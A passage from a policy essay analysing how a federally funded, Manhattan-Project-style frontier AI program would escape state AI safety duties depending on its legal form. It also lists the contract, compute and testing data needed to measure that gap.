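The uncovered share could become very large if the government put most frontier training under federal contract, an idea that has official backers. Cowan recounts in *The Soldier's Servant* that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It proposed multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating, which moves a contract ahead of a supplier's other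 orders.

Cowan treats this as evidence that the government already regards AI as a weapons program. That goes too far, because the commission can only recommend and Congress hasn't created the program. Current policy also weighs against Cowan's reading. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them when a voluntary accord with them was signed in September 2026.

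If Congress created a national project, its legal form would matter more than its budget, even if the project paid for 80% of frontier training.

| Form of the project | Main exemption | State coverage of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train in their own data centers; contracts don't mention state duties | Federal-activity exclusion | Nearly all duties remain |
| Same, but contracts forbid publication or prescribe safeguards | Contract-conflict clause in California; preemption elsewhere if federal law requires the terms | Public reports and some framework duties disappear |
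| Government owns the sites and models; contractors run them | Federal immunity under *Goodyear* | Almost none remains |

If a federal project resembled the original Manhattan Project, with federally owned plants under private management, the uncovered share of frontier development would rise from about 1% to about 80%. If it resembled an ordinary research contract, the share might barely change. In intermediate cases, secrecy could account for much of the increase, because a project that paid for most frontier research could give the government enough control over the results to classify them.

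The contractors would also have a stronger immunity argument than today's suppliers, because training a model to federal orders, in a program that Congress created for national defense, looks much more like a distinctly federal function. A state could still regulate whatever the companies sold to the public, but that would matter less if the best models never went on sale.

### The data that would replace these estimates

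Most of the missing facts exist, but the public and state officials can't see them. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. According to Infobae, one such agreement can reach $500 million without notice to Congress, and only people with government or military email addresses can enter the Tradewinds marketplace. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon for the full terms of its eight classified-network agreements and whether all eight companies had accepted the same language.

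| Measure | Figure needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Amounts committed and paid to each frontier developer, apart from ceilings | Department of War |
| Computing power | Chip-hours that went into training or adapting models for federal customers | Developers and the Energy Department |
| Models | Every model and version above 10^26 operations, with its main customer | Developers |
| Danger | Test results and accidents for military versions, compared with public ones | Department of War and developers |
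| Legal effect | State duties that developers have treated as displaced by a contract or by federal law | Developers |

Congress may collect some of this information. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary of defense create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports to the department wouldn't necessarily reach a state attorney general, but they could give congressional committees a total to publish.

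California, New York and Illinois could also get the most useful numbers directly by requiring each developer to report what percentage of its training computation went to federal work in the past year, and how many state duties it declined to perform because of a federal contract or secrecy rule. A percentage discloses far less than a report on a particular model. The department might still object, because there are so few developers that a sudden rise from 1% to 10% would reveal to a foreign government that something large had begun.
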